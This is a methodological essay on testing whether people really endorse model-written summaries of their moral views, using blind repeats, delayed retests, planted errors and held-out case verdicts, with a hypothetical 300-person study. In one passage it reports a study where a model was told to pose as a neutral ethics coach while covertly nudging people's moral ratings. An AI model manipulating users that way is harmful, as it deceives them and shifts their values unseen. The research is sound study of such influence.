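# Checking whether people really endorse summaries of their own moral views: planted errors, blind repeats, delayed retests and case verdicts

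## Why agreement with a summary of one's own views needs checking

In elicitation with feedback, a researcher collects some of a person's answers, writes a short summary of the views behind them and asks the person whether it is right. Researchers have used versions of this method to study moral opinions, personal values and communication styles, and some AI developers use it to fit a system's behaviour to the people it serves. In recent work, a language model often writes the summary.

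People often agree with summaries of their views that are wrong, and many will accept and argue for the opposite of an answer they gave minutes earlier, so agreement alone doesn't establish that a summary is correct. To check it, researchers can ask the questions twice before showing people their answers or the summary, plant deliberate errors in the summary, ask the questions again days or weeks later, and compare the accepted summary with people's judgments about particular cases.

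### How the procedure runs

In a hypothetical study, 300 people each judge 40 short cases. In one case, a nurse lies to a dying patient about his son's arrest. In another, a clerk leaks a file that proves his employer's fraud. Participants say whether each act was permissible, and each judgment is called a case verdict. A language model then reads a participant's verdicts on 20 of the cases and writes a summary of six statements meant to describe that person's views. One statement might be "Lying is acceptable when the truth would only cause pain."

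The participant then reads the summary and accepts or corrects each statement. The model rewrites any statement the participant corrected, and the exchange continues until the participant endorses the summary by saying that it expresses their view. The model never receives the participant's verdicts on the other 20 cases, so these held-out verdicts can later be used to test the summary. The study produces 12,000 verdicts, half of them held out, and 1,800 statements across all 300 participants.

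Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a working system along these lines. In the first of their two studies, 21 participants looked at episodes in which a simulated agent picked apples in an orchard shared with other agents. They commented on whether the agent behaved respectfully and why. A language model then listed features that might have driven their judgments and others they might have overlooked, and the participants replied to both. In the full design, people whose views have shifted comment again until they confirm that their views have settled, but the study allowed only one pass to save time. The model then prompted each participant about the episode for which its prediction was least certain. Finally, each participant labelled 50 scenarios to test the model's predictions.

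Designers want people to endorse summaries of their views partly because no other person or record can settle what someone values. Verdicts on cases are a poor substitute on their own, since people misread cases, judge them when tired and miss features they would consider important if somebody pointed them out. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, argue that only the person a profile describes can judge whether it is fit to represent them. Designers also want endorsement for legitimacy. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has asked for principles of AI alignment that win "reflective endorsement" from people whose moral beliefs differ. *Tailored to you* (2026) proposes the same concept as a guide for personalised AI, with a way for users to find and remove what they have shared when they cannot endorse its use.

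In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a model infer the values of 20 people from about a month of casual chat and show them the result. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues call what they measured perceived alignment and distinguish it from actual alignment, because a persuasive explanation can convince people whether or not it is accurate.

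### Choice blindness and the 2012 moral survey

Choice blindness is accepting, and often defending, an altered version of one's own choice or answer without reporting the change. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it. Participants chose the more attractive of two female faces, took the chosen photograph and explained their choice. In 3 of the 15 rounds, a card trick left them holding the rejected photograph instead. They failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

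A confabulation is a reason that a speaker offers in good faith but that cannot have produced the choice. Confabulation does not depend on a trick. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a much older experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by citing differences in the stockings, not position. A participant's fluent defence of a summary is therefore weak evidence that they held the view before reading it.

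Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method from faces to moral opinions. They recruited 160 people aged 17 to 69 who were walking through a park to take a short survey. Of these, 81 rated twelve general moral principles, for example that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 rated twelve statements about issues then prominent in the Swedish media, including government surveillance of e-mail, buying sex and sheltering immigrants due for deportation. Everyone used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (completely agree).

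The survey filled two pages on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered versions with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were beside the reversed statements. A person who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted to.

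The experimenter asked each participant to read three statements aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explain their ratings. After each reading, the experimenter restated the apparent opinion as a question ("so you do agree that ...?"), which left little room for confusion about what a number on the scale meant. Hall and colleagues had also told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge or dispute their opinions, to minimize any embarrassment about correcting an answer.

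Hall and colleagues also counted corrections generously, including any reversal where the participant showed any sign of noticing it on the spot or said during the debriefing that something had felt wrong. They left out 36 trials in which the rating was neutral, since reversal changes nothing there, and 13 in which the trick failed, leaving 271 trials. For the principles, participants corrected 33.8% of the reversals on the spot and afterwards claimed to have noticed another 10.6%, for a total of 44.4% (the paper's running text gives 8% for the later claims). For the current issues, the figures were 48.6% and 1.4%, for a total of 50.0%. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Those who objected nearly always blamed themselves, saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

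Weak opinions only partly explain why people miss these reversals. Participants corrected reversals more often when their original rating was further from neutral, but they still failed to detect 31.4% of reversals of the most extreme ratings, 1 and 9. Reversing an extreme rating also changes it more than reversing a moderate one, so the higher correction rate may be due as much to the larger change as to firmer opinions. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at detecting reversals than the others, but politically active participants detected more when the statements concerned current issues.

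Hall and colleagues then had three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings. When a participant had accepted a reversal, the raters' estimates of the speaker's position closely followed the reversed rating (a correlation of .71), and 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original position at least once. A person's acceptance of a statement minutes after answering is therefore a poor guide to whether it matches the answer. This holds even if opinions that are so easily reversed were never real, or if the rating scale missed people's true attitudes. Hall and colleagues resist the first explanation because it would imply that about half the Swedish population has no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. If the second were right, the participants who argued the reversed view so convincingly would themselves need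 persuading that the scale was at fault.

It is less certain how far the result applies to a summary written by a model. Participants in the park saw their own ratings on their own form, and had little reason to suspect that the form had been changed. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two experiments on political opinions in which this seems to have mattered. Participants corrected 12% of the alterations when the experimenters used a magic trick on paper and 41% under a less magical procedure. The suggested explanation is that people who see answers they apparently wrote themselves conclude that the answers must be theirs, because otherwise they would have made several large mistakes. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a conjecture. If it is right, people should object more readily to a summary they know a model wrote. However, a summary is less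 precise than a rating, so people have no exact answer to compare it with. People can also miss changes when they work on a computer, as the annotators in Wu's online experiment did for 91% of swaps between AI responses.

### Five reasons for accepting a summary

A participant in the invented study who accepts all six statements may have done so because:

- the summary is right;
- it is too vague to be wrong;
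- they did not check it;
- they noticed an error but said nothing;
- reading the summary changed their mind.

The endorsement looks the same in every case.

Summaries can be accurate, or accurate enough. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that, in the study using a month of chats, the model's estimates of people's values correlated moderately with their answers to a questionnaire, at about .58. Yet 18 of the 20 participants agreed that a graph the model had drawn from their chats was accurate. The two figures are not directly comparable because the graph and the estimates were different products, but they are a reason not to treat near-universal approval as near-perfect accuracy. The questionnaire is not definitive either. When participants compared two unlabelled charts, 5 of the 20 preferred the model's chart to the one based on their own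 answers.

People readily agree with vague summaries of their views. "You value honesty, but you recognise that circumstances matter" would suit almost all of the 300 participants, whatever they said about the nurse and the clerk. Psychologists call this readiness to see oneself in a general description the Barnum effect, or the Forer effect. *Divination by Prompt*, a 2026 study of fortune-telling with language models, uses it to explain why users of a Chinese social media site called readings by the model DeepSeek accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The users applied general statements to the details of their own lives. The posts cannot show how common this reaction is, because believers are more likely to join such discussions and a strikingly accurate reading makes a better post than a wrong one. Each statement in a summary of moral views should therefore be worded so that some pattern of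 verdicts would contradict it, since otherwise it is uninformative.

People may fail to check a summary because they haven't read it carefully. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes a trap question that appears to ask which sports a person plays, while a long paragraph above the answers contains an instruction to ignore them and click elsewhere. In the study that introduced it, over 30% of participants ticked their sports. But a person can also read a statement attentively and never compare it with what they think. The participants in the park, for example, had read the reversed statements aloud. A summary study that only makes sure people spend long enough on the page would miss this second problem.

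Some people notice an error and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and asked which was more beautiful. In 8 of 30 rounds, they then presented the rejected picture as the chosen one. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, shown a sheet of all the pairs, they correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and they rarely picked an unswapped pair. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, whether or not they objected. Ten people never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had still given reasons for choosing the wrong picture.

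With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, a second group of 23 people could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report. The estimate relies on later memory, and they acknowledge that it may not fully apply to paper tricks, where people might be more likely to think they had misremembered, or might hesitate to accuse an experimenter standing in front of them. It is still a serious objection to treating every missed correction as a failure to notice. In a summary study, a participant who sees that a statement is wrong but clicks "agree" out of politeness gives the same recorded answer as one who never looked at it.

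Feedback on people's views can also create the views it describes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people come to like a rejected option more within seconds of seeing it presented as their choice. The Choice Blindness Lab's *Current Research*, an overview from Hall and Johansson's group in Lund, describes people changing their preferences in light of what they believe they chose before. Feedback can influence people even when it isn't false. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers instructed a model to act as an ethics coach "with neutral position" while nudging people's ratings of an immoral event, upwards if they had started below the midpoint of the scale and downwards if they had started above it. They also told the model not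 to state the direction. A participant could easily have taken the conversation for help in thinking the matter through.

The apple-picking study shows how this makes evaluation difficult. Blair and colleagues report that their reflective dialogue improved the accuracy of the model's predictions by 9 to 12% over a version without it. But participants labelled the 50 test scenarios after this dialogue. The dialogue may have improved accuracy by bringing out what they already valued, or by supplying the terms in which they then judged the scenarios.

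### When a change of mind is a good one

Changing one's mind after reading a summary is often reasonable, and many designers hope for it. Suppose a participant reads "Lying is acceptable when the truth would only cause pain" and remembers that she condemned a doctor's lie in another case. She realises that she objects to lying to someone who has asked a direct question, and she corrects the statement. She can give a good reason for the change, one that would support the new view no matter who had written the summary. By contrast, someone moved only by the feedback drifts towards the statement because it was labelled as their own view, and would have drifted towards the opposite statement if that had carried the label.

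*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a related distinction between "gains in wisdom", in which a person clarifies what was important or balances it against something else that matters, and shifts in focus, in which they decide that something fundamentally different is important. To collect examples of gains in wisdom, its researchers had GPT-4 write stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether that person had become wiser. The distinction is useful, but the procedure raises the same worry as the summaries, because the researchers designed the stories to suggest an improvement.

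Evidence from a person's own conduct gives better support than a label alone. Shang and colleagues had a model rate how 20 employees communicate at work, then showed each employee the model's ratings beside their own, with the meeting and chat excerpts the model had relied on. Some participants changed their self-ratings after reading the excerpts, and others found places where the model had mischaracterised them. Some caution is still needed, because the model consistently overrated socially desirable traits and people may need little evidence to accept a flattering correction.

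### Two meanings of "manipulation check"

Tests of endorsement are sometimes called "manipulation checks", but that term already has a different meaning in experimental psychology. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, define the usual manipulation check as a measure of whether an experimental treatment produced the intended internal state. For example, to study the effects of anxiety, researchers may show one group a frightening video and another group landscapes, and ask both groups how anxious they feel. Hauser and colleagues found such checks in a third of 614 empirical papers from five psychology journals.

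Applied to endorsement, the phrase means a test of whether people's agreement responds to errors, in which the researcher alters a statement and watches whether the participant objects. The alteration is used to measure that response, not to check whether a treatment worked. The trap question about sports comes closest to this use, though it tests only whether people read instructions. "Planted discrepancy" and "catch trial" are clearer names for a statement that the researcher deliberately alters before showing it back to the participant.

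Both kinds of check can change how participants respond afterwards. Hauser and colleagues argue that checks can have this effect, citing evidence that people who have just passed a trap question answer later problems more reflectively. A participant who catches a planted error in the first statement of a summary may likewise read the other five more suspiciously than usual.

### Matching the safeguards to the reasons

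No single safeguard distinguishes between all five reasons for accepting a summary. In a blind repeat, people answer the questions a second time without seeing their earlier answers or any summary. If this is done before the feedback, it shows how much answers vary without it. In a delayed retest, people answer the questions again days or weeks after the feedback.

| Why the person accepted the summary | Blind repeat before feedback | Planted discrepancies | Delayed retest | Comparison with held-out case verdicts |
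|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is right | Shows whether the verdicts are steady enough for any summary to fit them | Acceptance carries more weight if the person objects to errors | Weak support if the view persists | Main test: the summary should predict the verdicts |
| It is too vague to be wrong | No help | Little help: the opposite of a vague statement may be just as acceptable | No help | Main test: a vague statement predicts no particular verdict |
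| They did not check | No help | Main test | No help | Indirect: can reveal an error that the person let pass |
| They noticed an error but said nothing | No help | Partial: only follow-up questions can tell silence from not checking | Little help | Indirect: can reveal the error but not why the person kept quiet |
| The feedback changed their mind | Supplies the baseline for judging later change | No help, and an accepted error may itself change the person's mind | Main test, though it cannot tell good reasons from bad | Partial: a conflict with earlier verdicts may mean a changed mind or a wrong summary |

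## Asking again before anything is shown back

When people judge the same cases again in a blind repeat, some verdicts will differ from the first round even though nobody has tried to influence them. The share that differ is the baseline disagreement, which researchers need to interpret later changes. If a participant excuses the lying nurse before reading the summary of her views and condemns him afterwards, the summary may have changed her mind, or her answers to such questions may vary from week to week anyway.

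### Running the repeat

In the hypothetical study, the 300 participants could judge all 40 cases in one session, judge 20 of them again a week later, and read their summaries immediately afterward. Researchers should draw ten of the repeated cases at random from those the model used to write the summary, and ten from the held-out cases. Repeating only the hardest cases would make the baseline for changed verdicts too high for the rest, because people change their verdicts on hard cases much more often than on easy ones.

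The facts of each case, the question and the answer options should stay the same between rounds. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 people, which found that people's ranking of two actions as more or less moral can reverse when researchers elicit the judgment in a different but logically equivalent way. Switching from yes-or-no verdicts to ratings would therefore add disagreement unrelated to time. Rewording the cases carries a similar risk. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that measuring how far wording alters verdicts requires giving both wordings to the same people. That is a separate experiment, and combining it with a blind repeat would mix the effect of wording with changes over time.

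Researchers can make a repeated case harder to recognise by changing superficial details. In its second round, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) gave the characters new names that matched the old ones in gender, ethnicity and length. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. It randomly swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their characteristics on the screen.

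Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed each participant the dilemmas in the same order both times. This holds order effects constant but also hides them. Someone who judges the clerk harshly only because his case follows the nurse's will look consistent. Using a new random order in each round includes such effects in the baseline, which is better if later rounds will also use a random order.

No retest interval is ideal. People still remember many of their answers after 20 minutes, but after several months some will have changed their minds for good reasons and others will have left the study. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong waited six to eight days, and about a week seems a sensible default.

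### Who should be blind

Participants should not see their earlier answers or know in advance which cases will return. The interviewer should not know the earlier answers either, since one who remembers that someone excused the nurse may ask whether they "still" think so. If the interviewer is a language model, the researchers should start a new conversation without the transcript of the first.

The model that writes the summary should use only the first round of answers. If it used both rounds, it could build the summary around the answers that fit together best, and the second round would no longer be independent of the summary.

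Analysts can also bias the baseline. If participants answer in their own words, whoever decides whether an answer means "permissible" should not know what the participant said in the other round. Analysts should also set the rules for excluding people beforehand. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong dropped 68 of the 356 people who returned for the second round for failing an attention check. That rule is reasonable, but an analyst who could see who had changed their verdicts might treat those people as careless, and excluding them would make the baseline too low.

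### Why the repeat must come before feedback

Any answer that people give after reading a summary may echo it. Survey researchers see this problem when they show people their previous answers and ask whether anything has changed. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, note that people may accept the old answer as a judgment already made, and so report too little change. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's kidney-allocation judgments varied with the kind of feedback they received and its source.

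Feedback can therefore raise or lower the measured disagreement. Suppose 12% of verdicts would change in a week without feedback, but only 6% change among people who have just read their summaries. A researcher who had not repeated the questions before showing the summaries might conclude that these people have unusually firm views, when reading the summaries had reminded them what to say. If 20% changed instead, the researcher could not tell how much of that change would have happened without feedback.

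A single round of judgments before an intervention is not enough to tell whether the intervention changed a particular person's views. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that 124 people judged a set of moral dilemmas alone, then discussed 20 dilemmas a week later with one of two language models, one programmed to favour moral duties and the other to favour the best overall consequences. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so a clear difference between the groups would be evidence of influence. But one participant's change from the first week to the second could be influence or noise.

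Researchers could instead leave a random group without feedback and ask only that group again. This gives an average baseline with less repeat questioning, but it doesn't show which of the people who received feedback had unsteady answers beforehand, or on which cases.

### How often verdicts change without feedback

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong analysed answers from 288 people, nearly all of them British, to six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated whether the agent should act on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not). When they rated the dilemmas again six to eight days later, an average of 14% of ratings had crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. The average crossing covered 3.6 points, so most were more than small steps across the middle. About another 11% of ratings moved on to or off the midpoint,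 labelled "Neither", so a study that forced people to answer yes or no might find more than 14% disagreement.

More than half of participants (54%) crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, so the instability was not confined to a few erratic people. The correlation between the rounds was .66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, who had called such judgments highly consistent. A correlation is a poor substitute for the baseline disagreement because it doesn't show how many verdicts reversed.

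To find out whether people had reconsidered, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third round six to eight days later. This time, 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse it again, with about five times the odds of those who had not. Random slips would produce this pattern. If two answers differ because one was a slip, the third will disagree with the second about half the time, but after a lasting change of mind it should usually match the second. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and this group made about 19% of the reversals. People may forget their reasons, but nothing in the results suggests that most changes came from reflection.

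Boerstler and colleagues asked for many more repetitions. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between two kidney patients. The same six choices appeared in every session. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed data from 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed which patient should get the kidney. For three contested choices, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 were consistent on all six choices throughout.

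Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. Participants had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. On contested choices, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each characteristic, and found more instability where the two patients scored nearly the same. Some people may have been indifferent between the two, and someone who is indifferent can choose differently on different days while holding a stable view.

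Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so less often when nearly all the characteristics favored the same patient.

The kidney figures are not directly comparable with the 14% from the sacrificial dilemmas, because they give the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one, while the 14% is the share of pairs of answers that disagree. Pairs disagree more often than single answers depart, since either answer in a pair can be the one that departs. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, a departure rate of about 13% on the contested choices corresponds to roughly 20% disagreement between any two rounds.

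Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as responses to two questionnaires about morality. This is evidence against the worry that the strangeness of the dilemmas makes verdicts on them unusually unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a harder objection, that people may not take invented cases seriously and might be steadier when judging real events. If so, people's moral views may be steadier than these verdicts suggest, but that would not help a study that builds its summaries from invented cases.

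### From disagreement to an error rate

Suppose that a participant has a settled verdict on a case, but each time she answers she departs from it with probability *e*, because she misreads a detail, clicks the wrong button or weighs a close call differently that day. Her two answers differ if she departs from her verdict the first time but not the second, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*), or the second time but not the first, which has the same probability. The baseline disagreement, *d*, is therefore:

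*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

Solving for *e*, and taking the solution below one half, gives:

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

If 12% of verdicts differ between rounds, the square root is about 0.872 and *e* is about 6.4%. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, use the same formula for choices between gambles, where 32% disagreement gives an error rate of 20%. "Error" means a departure from the person's own settled answer, not a moral mistake. The error rate limits how accurately any summary can predict a person's verdicts.

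In the hypothetical study, 300 people repeat 20 cases each, which makes 6,000 pairs of verdicts. With 12% disagreement, 720 pairs differ. That is plenty of data for estimating the average, but 20 pairs per person are far too few for judging individuals. Even if every participant had the same 12% chance of changing each verdict, about 8% would change none and about 8% would change five or more. Researchers should not label the first group "consistent" and the second "confused" on this evidence.

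The formula assumes that each person's settled verdict stays the same between rounds, that departures from it in one round are independent of departures in the other, and that one error rate fits every person and every case. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

If some people really change their minds between rounds, the formula counts those changes as error. An error rate of 4%, with real changes on 5% of verdicts, also produces about 12% disagreement. Birnbaum and Bahra point out that random error should produce equal numbers of changes in each direction, which gives one check. If 500 of the 720 changes went from "permissible" to "not permissible" and only 220 went the other way, random error alone could not explain them. Disagreement above 50% would also rule out the model, because it assumes that people depart from their settled answer less than half the time. But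 passing both checks doesn't rule out real changes, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Another approach is to repeat a few cases within one session as well as between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did. People are unlikely to change a settled view within half an hour, so extra disagreement between sessions suggests real change. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, report that people choosing between gambles repeat their earlier choices more often than they would if every answer were independent, especially when the two occasions are close together. They attribute this to true preferences that vary between sessions. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, model these preferences as drifting gradually. But people could also be more consistent over short gaps because they remember their answers, so comparing disagreement within and between sessions can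 overstate how much their views have changed.

When error rates differ between cases, the estimated average can still be close to the true one, but it is less useful for interpreting changed verdicts. If all the disagreement came from half of the cases, those cases would have 24% disagreement and an error rate of 13.9%, while the others would have neither. The true average would be 7.0%, close to the 6.4% from the formula. But a changed verdict after feedback would mean something quite different on an easy case, where people almost never change their verdict unprompted, than on a hard one. Researchers should therefore report the baseline separately for easy and hard cases.

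### Memory, commitment and fatigue

Like other methods that compare repeated answers, the blind repeat assumes that people either don't remember their earlier answers or don't use them. Rettig and Blom call this an assumption of independence in *Memory Effects as a Source of Bias in Repeated Survey Measurement*. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) asked 115 current and former students how easy they found it to deal with important problems in life, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they asked the students to reproduce their answer, and 60% did so exactly.

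Some of those students may have guessed their earlier answer or worked it out from an unchanged opinion. Schwarz and colleagues therefore compared students who said they remembered their answer with those who said they didn't. In the first group 66% were right, and in the second 49%. They attribute the gap of 17 percentage points to memory. They also tried to disrupt the memory of half the students with a one-minute task, judging the grammar of sentences that contained fragments of the original question. The task made no detectable difference to how many students reproduced their answer.

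A longer gap helps more. Rettig and Struminskaya analysed 3,809 members of a German survey panel who had answered questions about the environment four months earlier. Only 29% of answers exactly matched the earlier ones, and the match rate differed by 7 points between people who claimed to remember their answers and people who didn't. People recalled answers at the ends of the scale better than moderate ones. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023) had found the same pattern after 20 minutes in *Memory Effects*. So in a study of moral verdicts, remembered answers may make the people with the strongest opinions look steadier than they are.

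These experiments measured whether people *could* recall an answer when asked to, not whether they would use it when judging a case again. But if participants copied a remembered verdict on 17% of the repeats, a measured disagreement of 12% would mean a true figure of about 14.5%, and the error rate would be 7.8% rather than 6.4%. The baseline would then be too low, and some ordinary instability after feedback would look like an effect of the summary.

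Remembering earlier answers matters more when people want to be consistent. Schwarz and colleagues cite research in which about half of the participants strongly preferred consistency. The pressure to be consistent may be greater for moral questions, because people see leaders who abandon a moral stance as hypocritical, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note. A participant who condemned the clerk last week may condemn him again partly to avoid seeming unprincipled. Researchers can reduce this pressure by asking participants for today's judgment and telling them it need not match their earlier answers.

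The extra round also costs money and loses participants. If each case takes half a minute, repeating 20 cases with 300 people takes 50 hours of their time, or $600 at the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid. Dropout is the larger problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong started with 461 people and had 288 after two rounds. At that rate, a study would have to recruit 480 people to end with 300. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410, of whom only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks. People who stay to the end are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so their verdicts may be steadier than average.

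Participants who stay may get tired. Keswani and colleagues found that many of the steadier participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been saving effort or learning through practice what they cared about most. The choices alone don't show which. If they were learning, the questions had helped to form the views the researchers were trying to measure.

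### Testing whether the questions change people

The Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, tests whether measuring people before a treatment changes them or alters their response to the treatment. Usually, half of the participants take a test beforehand and half do not. Within each half, some participants are randomly chosen to receive the treatment, and everyone takes the test at the end.

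A study of summaries needs a small adaptation, because the model can't write a summary for someone who has judged no cases. All 300 participants therefore complete the first session, and the blind repeat takes the place of the preliminary test. The model writes a summary for everyone, but the researchers show it to only half. In a final round, they measure how often each person's verdicts match what that person's summary implies. The results might look like this, with 75 people in each group:

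| Group | Blind repeat | Reads the summary | Final verdicts that match the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 84% |
| B | Yes | No | 76% |
| C | No | Yes | 79% |
| D | No | No | 75% |

The effect of the repeat alone is 1 point here (B compared with D). Reading the summary adds 4 points without the repeat (C minus D) and 8 points with it (A minus B). If that difference were real, the repeat would have made people more responsive to the summary, perhaps because they had just been thinking about the cases.

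However, 300 people are too few to establish it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, the 4-point difference between the two effects has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Halving the margin would take 1,200 people. Most studies of summaries could not afford that many, so it would make more sense for one large study to run the test and for smaller ones to rely on its result.

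The adapted design also can't show whether the first session changed people, since everyone took part in it. To find out, researchers need a new group who judge the cases for the first time in the same week that the others repeat them. If the newcomers condemn the clerk as often as the returning participants do, the first session probably didn't shift opinion in one direction, though it could still have made some people more likely to condemn the clerk and others less likely.

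### Errors that repeat themselves

A participant who misreads a question in the same way twice will look reliable. Suppose someone takes "permissible" to mean "legal". He says both times that leaking the employer's file was not permissible, though he admires the clerk for doing it. His verdicts match on the blind repeat, and the model may write that he values loyalty to employers. Asking a few participants to explain the question in their own words would reveal the misreading, and so might a free-text box after each verdict.

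The same applies to any influence that is present in both rounds. If the description of the nurse's case makes the patient's son sound contemptible, it will do so again a week later. An interviewer whose tone suggests disapproval may draw the same cautious answers twice. Landy and colleagues' findings imply that even a neutral answer format can favour one moral ranking over another, and a repeat in the same format would reproduce that ranking. To detect such influences, researchers have to vary the wording, interviewer or format with a separate group of participants, so that the changes don't affect the baseline.

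## Planting altered statements to see whether people check

A participant may give steady verdicts and still miss a mistake in her summary, so researchers can plant one and record whether she objects. The catch rate is the share of planted mistakes to which people object. It depends heavily on how researchers write the altered statements, where they put them and what they count as an objection.

### Writing the alteration

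Suppose the model has written "Lying is acceptable when the truth would only cause pain" for one participant. She excused the nurse's lie and the clerk's leak, condemned a salesman who lied about a car's brakes, and saw nothing wrong in a sister who told her brother a painful truth. Researchers could replace the statement with any of these:

| Kind of alteration | Altered statement | Verdict that contradicts it |
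|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | Lying is wrong even when the truth would only cause pain. | The nurse's lie was permissible. |
| Shift in strength | People ought to lie when the truth would only cause pain. | The sister's honesty was permissible. |
| Dropped qualification | Lying is acceptable. | The salesman's lie was not permissible. |
| Another person's statement | Employees should keep their employer's secrets, even about a crime. | The clerk's leak was permissible. |

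Researchers should alter only statements that a participant's verdicts clearly support, and the altered version should contradict at least one verdict she gave in both rounds of the blind repeat. Otherwise she may be right to accept it. If the model wrongly wrote that she disapproves of leaks, reversing the statement would make it correct, and the researchers would count her acceptance as a failure. This is a bigger problem with summaries than in choice blindness experiments, where researchers alter people's own answers and know what the originals were, because a model's summary is a guess.

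A neutral view has no opposite, which is why Hall and colleagues left neutral ratings out of their analysis. A participant who condemned three leaks and excused three others for no evident reason also has no view on leaks to reverse, because "leaks are usually wrong" and "leaks are usually acceptable" fit her verdicts equally well. Researchers can still attribute a stronger view to her than she holds, such as "leaks are always wrong", but they should analyse that as a shift in strength. They should also report how many people had too few firm views for a reversal. If they drop those people, the catch rate describes only the more opinionated participants.

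### Unaltered statements as controls

A participant who objects to every statement will catch every altered one, so researchers also need the false-alarm rate, the share of correct statements to which people object. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between faces and sometimes showed them the rejected face as their choice. People objected less than 5% of the time when shown the face they had chosen, so they weren't simply objecting to every face.

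In a summary study, the unaltered statements may also be wrong, so an objection to one could be a genuine correction. To measure false alarms, researchers should use only unaltered statements that fit every relevant verdict in both rounds. These controls should also match the altered statements in style. If researchers edit the altered statements by hand and leave the rest in the model's prose, an attentive reader could tell them apart. Having the same model reword both kinds removes most of that difference, and researchers can check for any that remains by asking a few outside readers to pick out the altered statements.

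### Position, corrections and coding

People object more often as they encounter more alterations. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people each saw three altered ratings and detected 35% of the first, 40% of the second and 47% of the third. Grassi and colleagues saw the same trend with photographs, where only 10 of 41 people objected to the first swap.

Planting only one altered statement per summary, in a random position, avoids most of this. The hypothetical study would still have 300 planted statements. Because each one replaces a genuine statement, researchers who want the participant's endorsement of the genuine version must show it to her afterwards.

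Correcting a statement should be easy and unremarkable. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019) put a "change" icon beside every answer from the start, so using it needed no special explanation. If participants seemed to think something was wrong, the experimenter told them they could change the answer. Marchant and colleagues included "I chose the other card" among the buttons for explaining a choice. Their online experiment used "I actually prefer the other face" instead, which is a weaker hint that the experimenters might have switched the cards.

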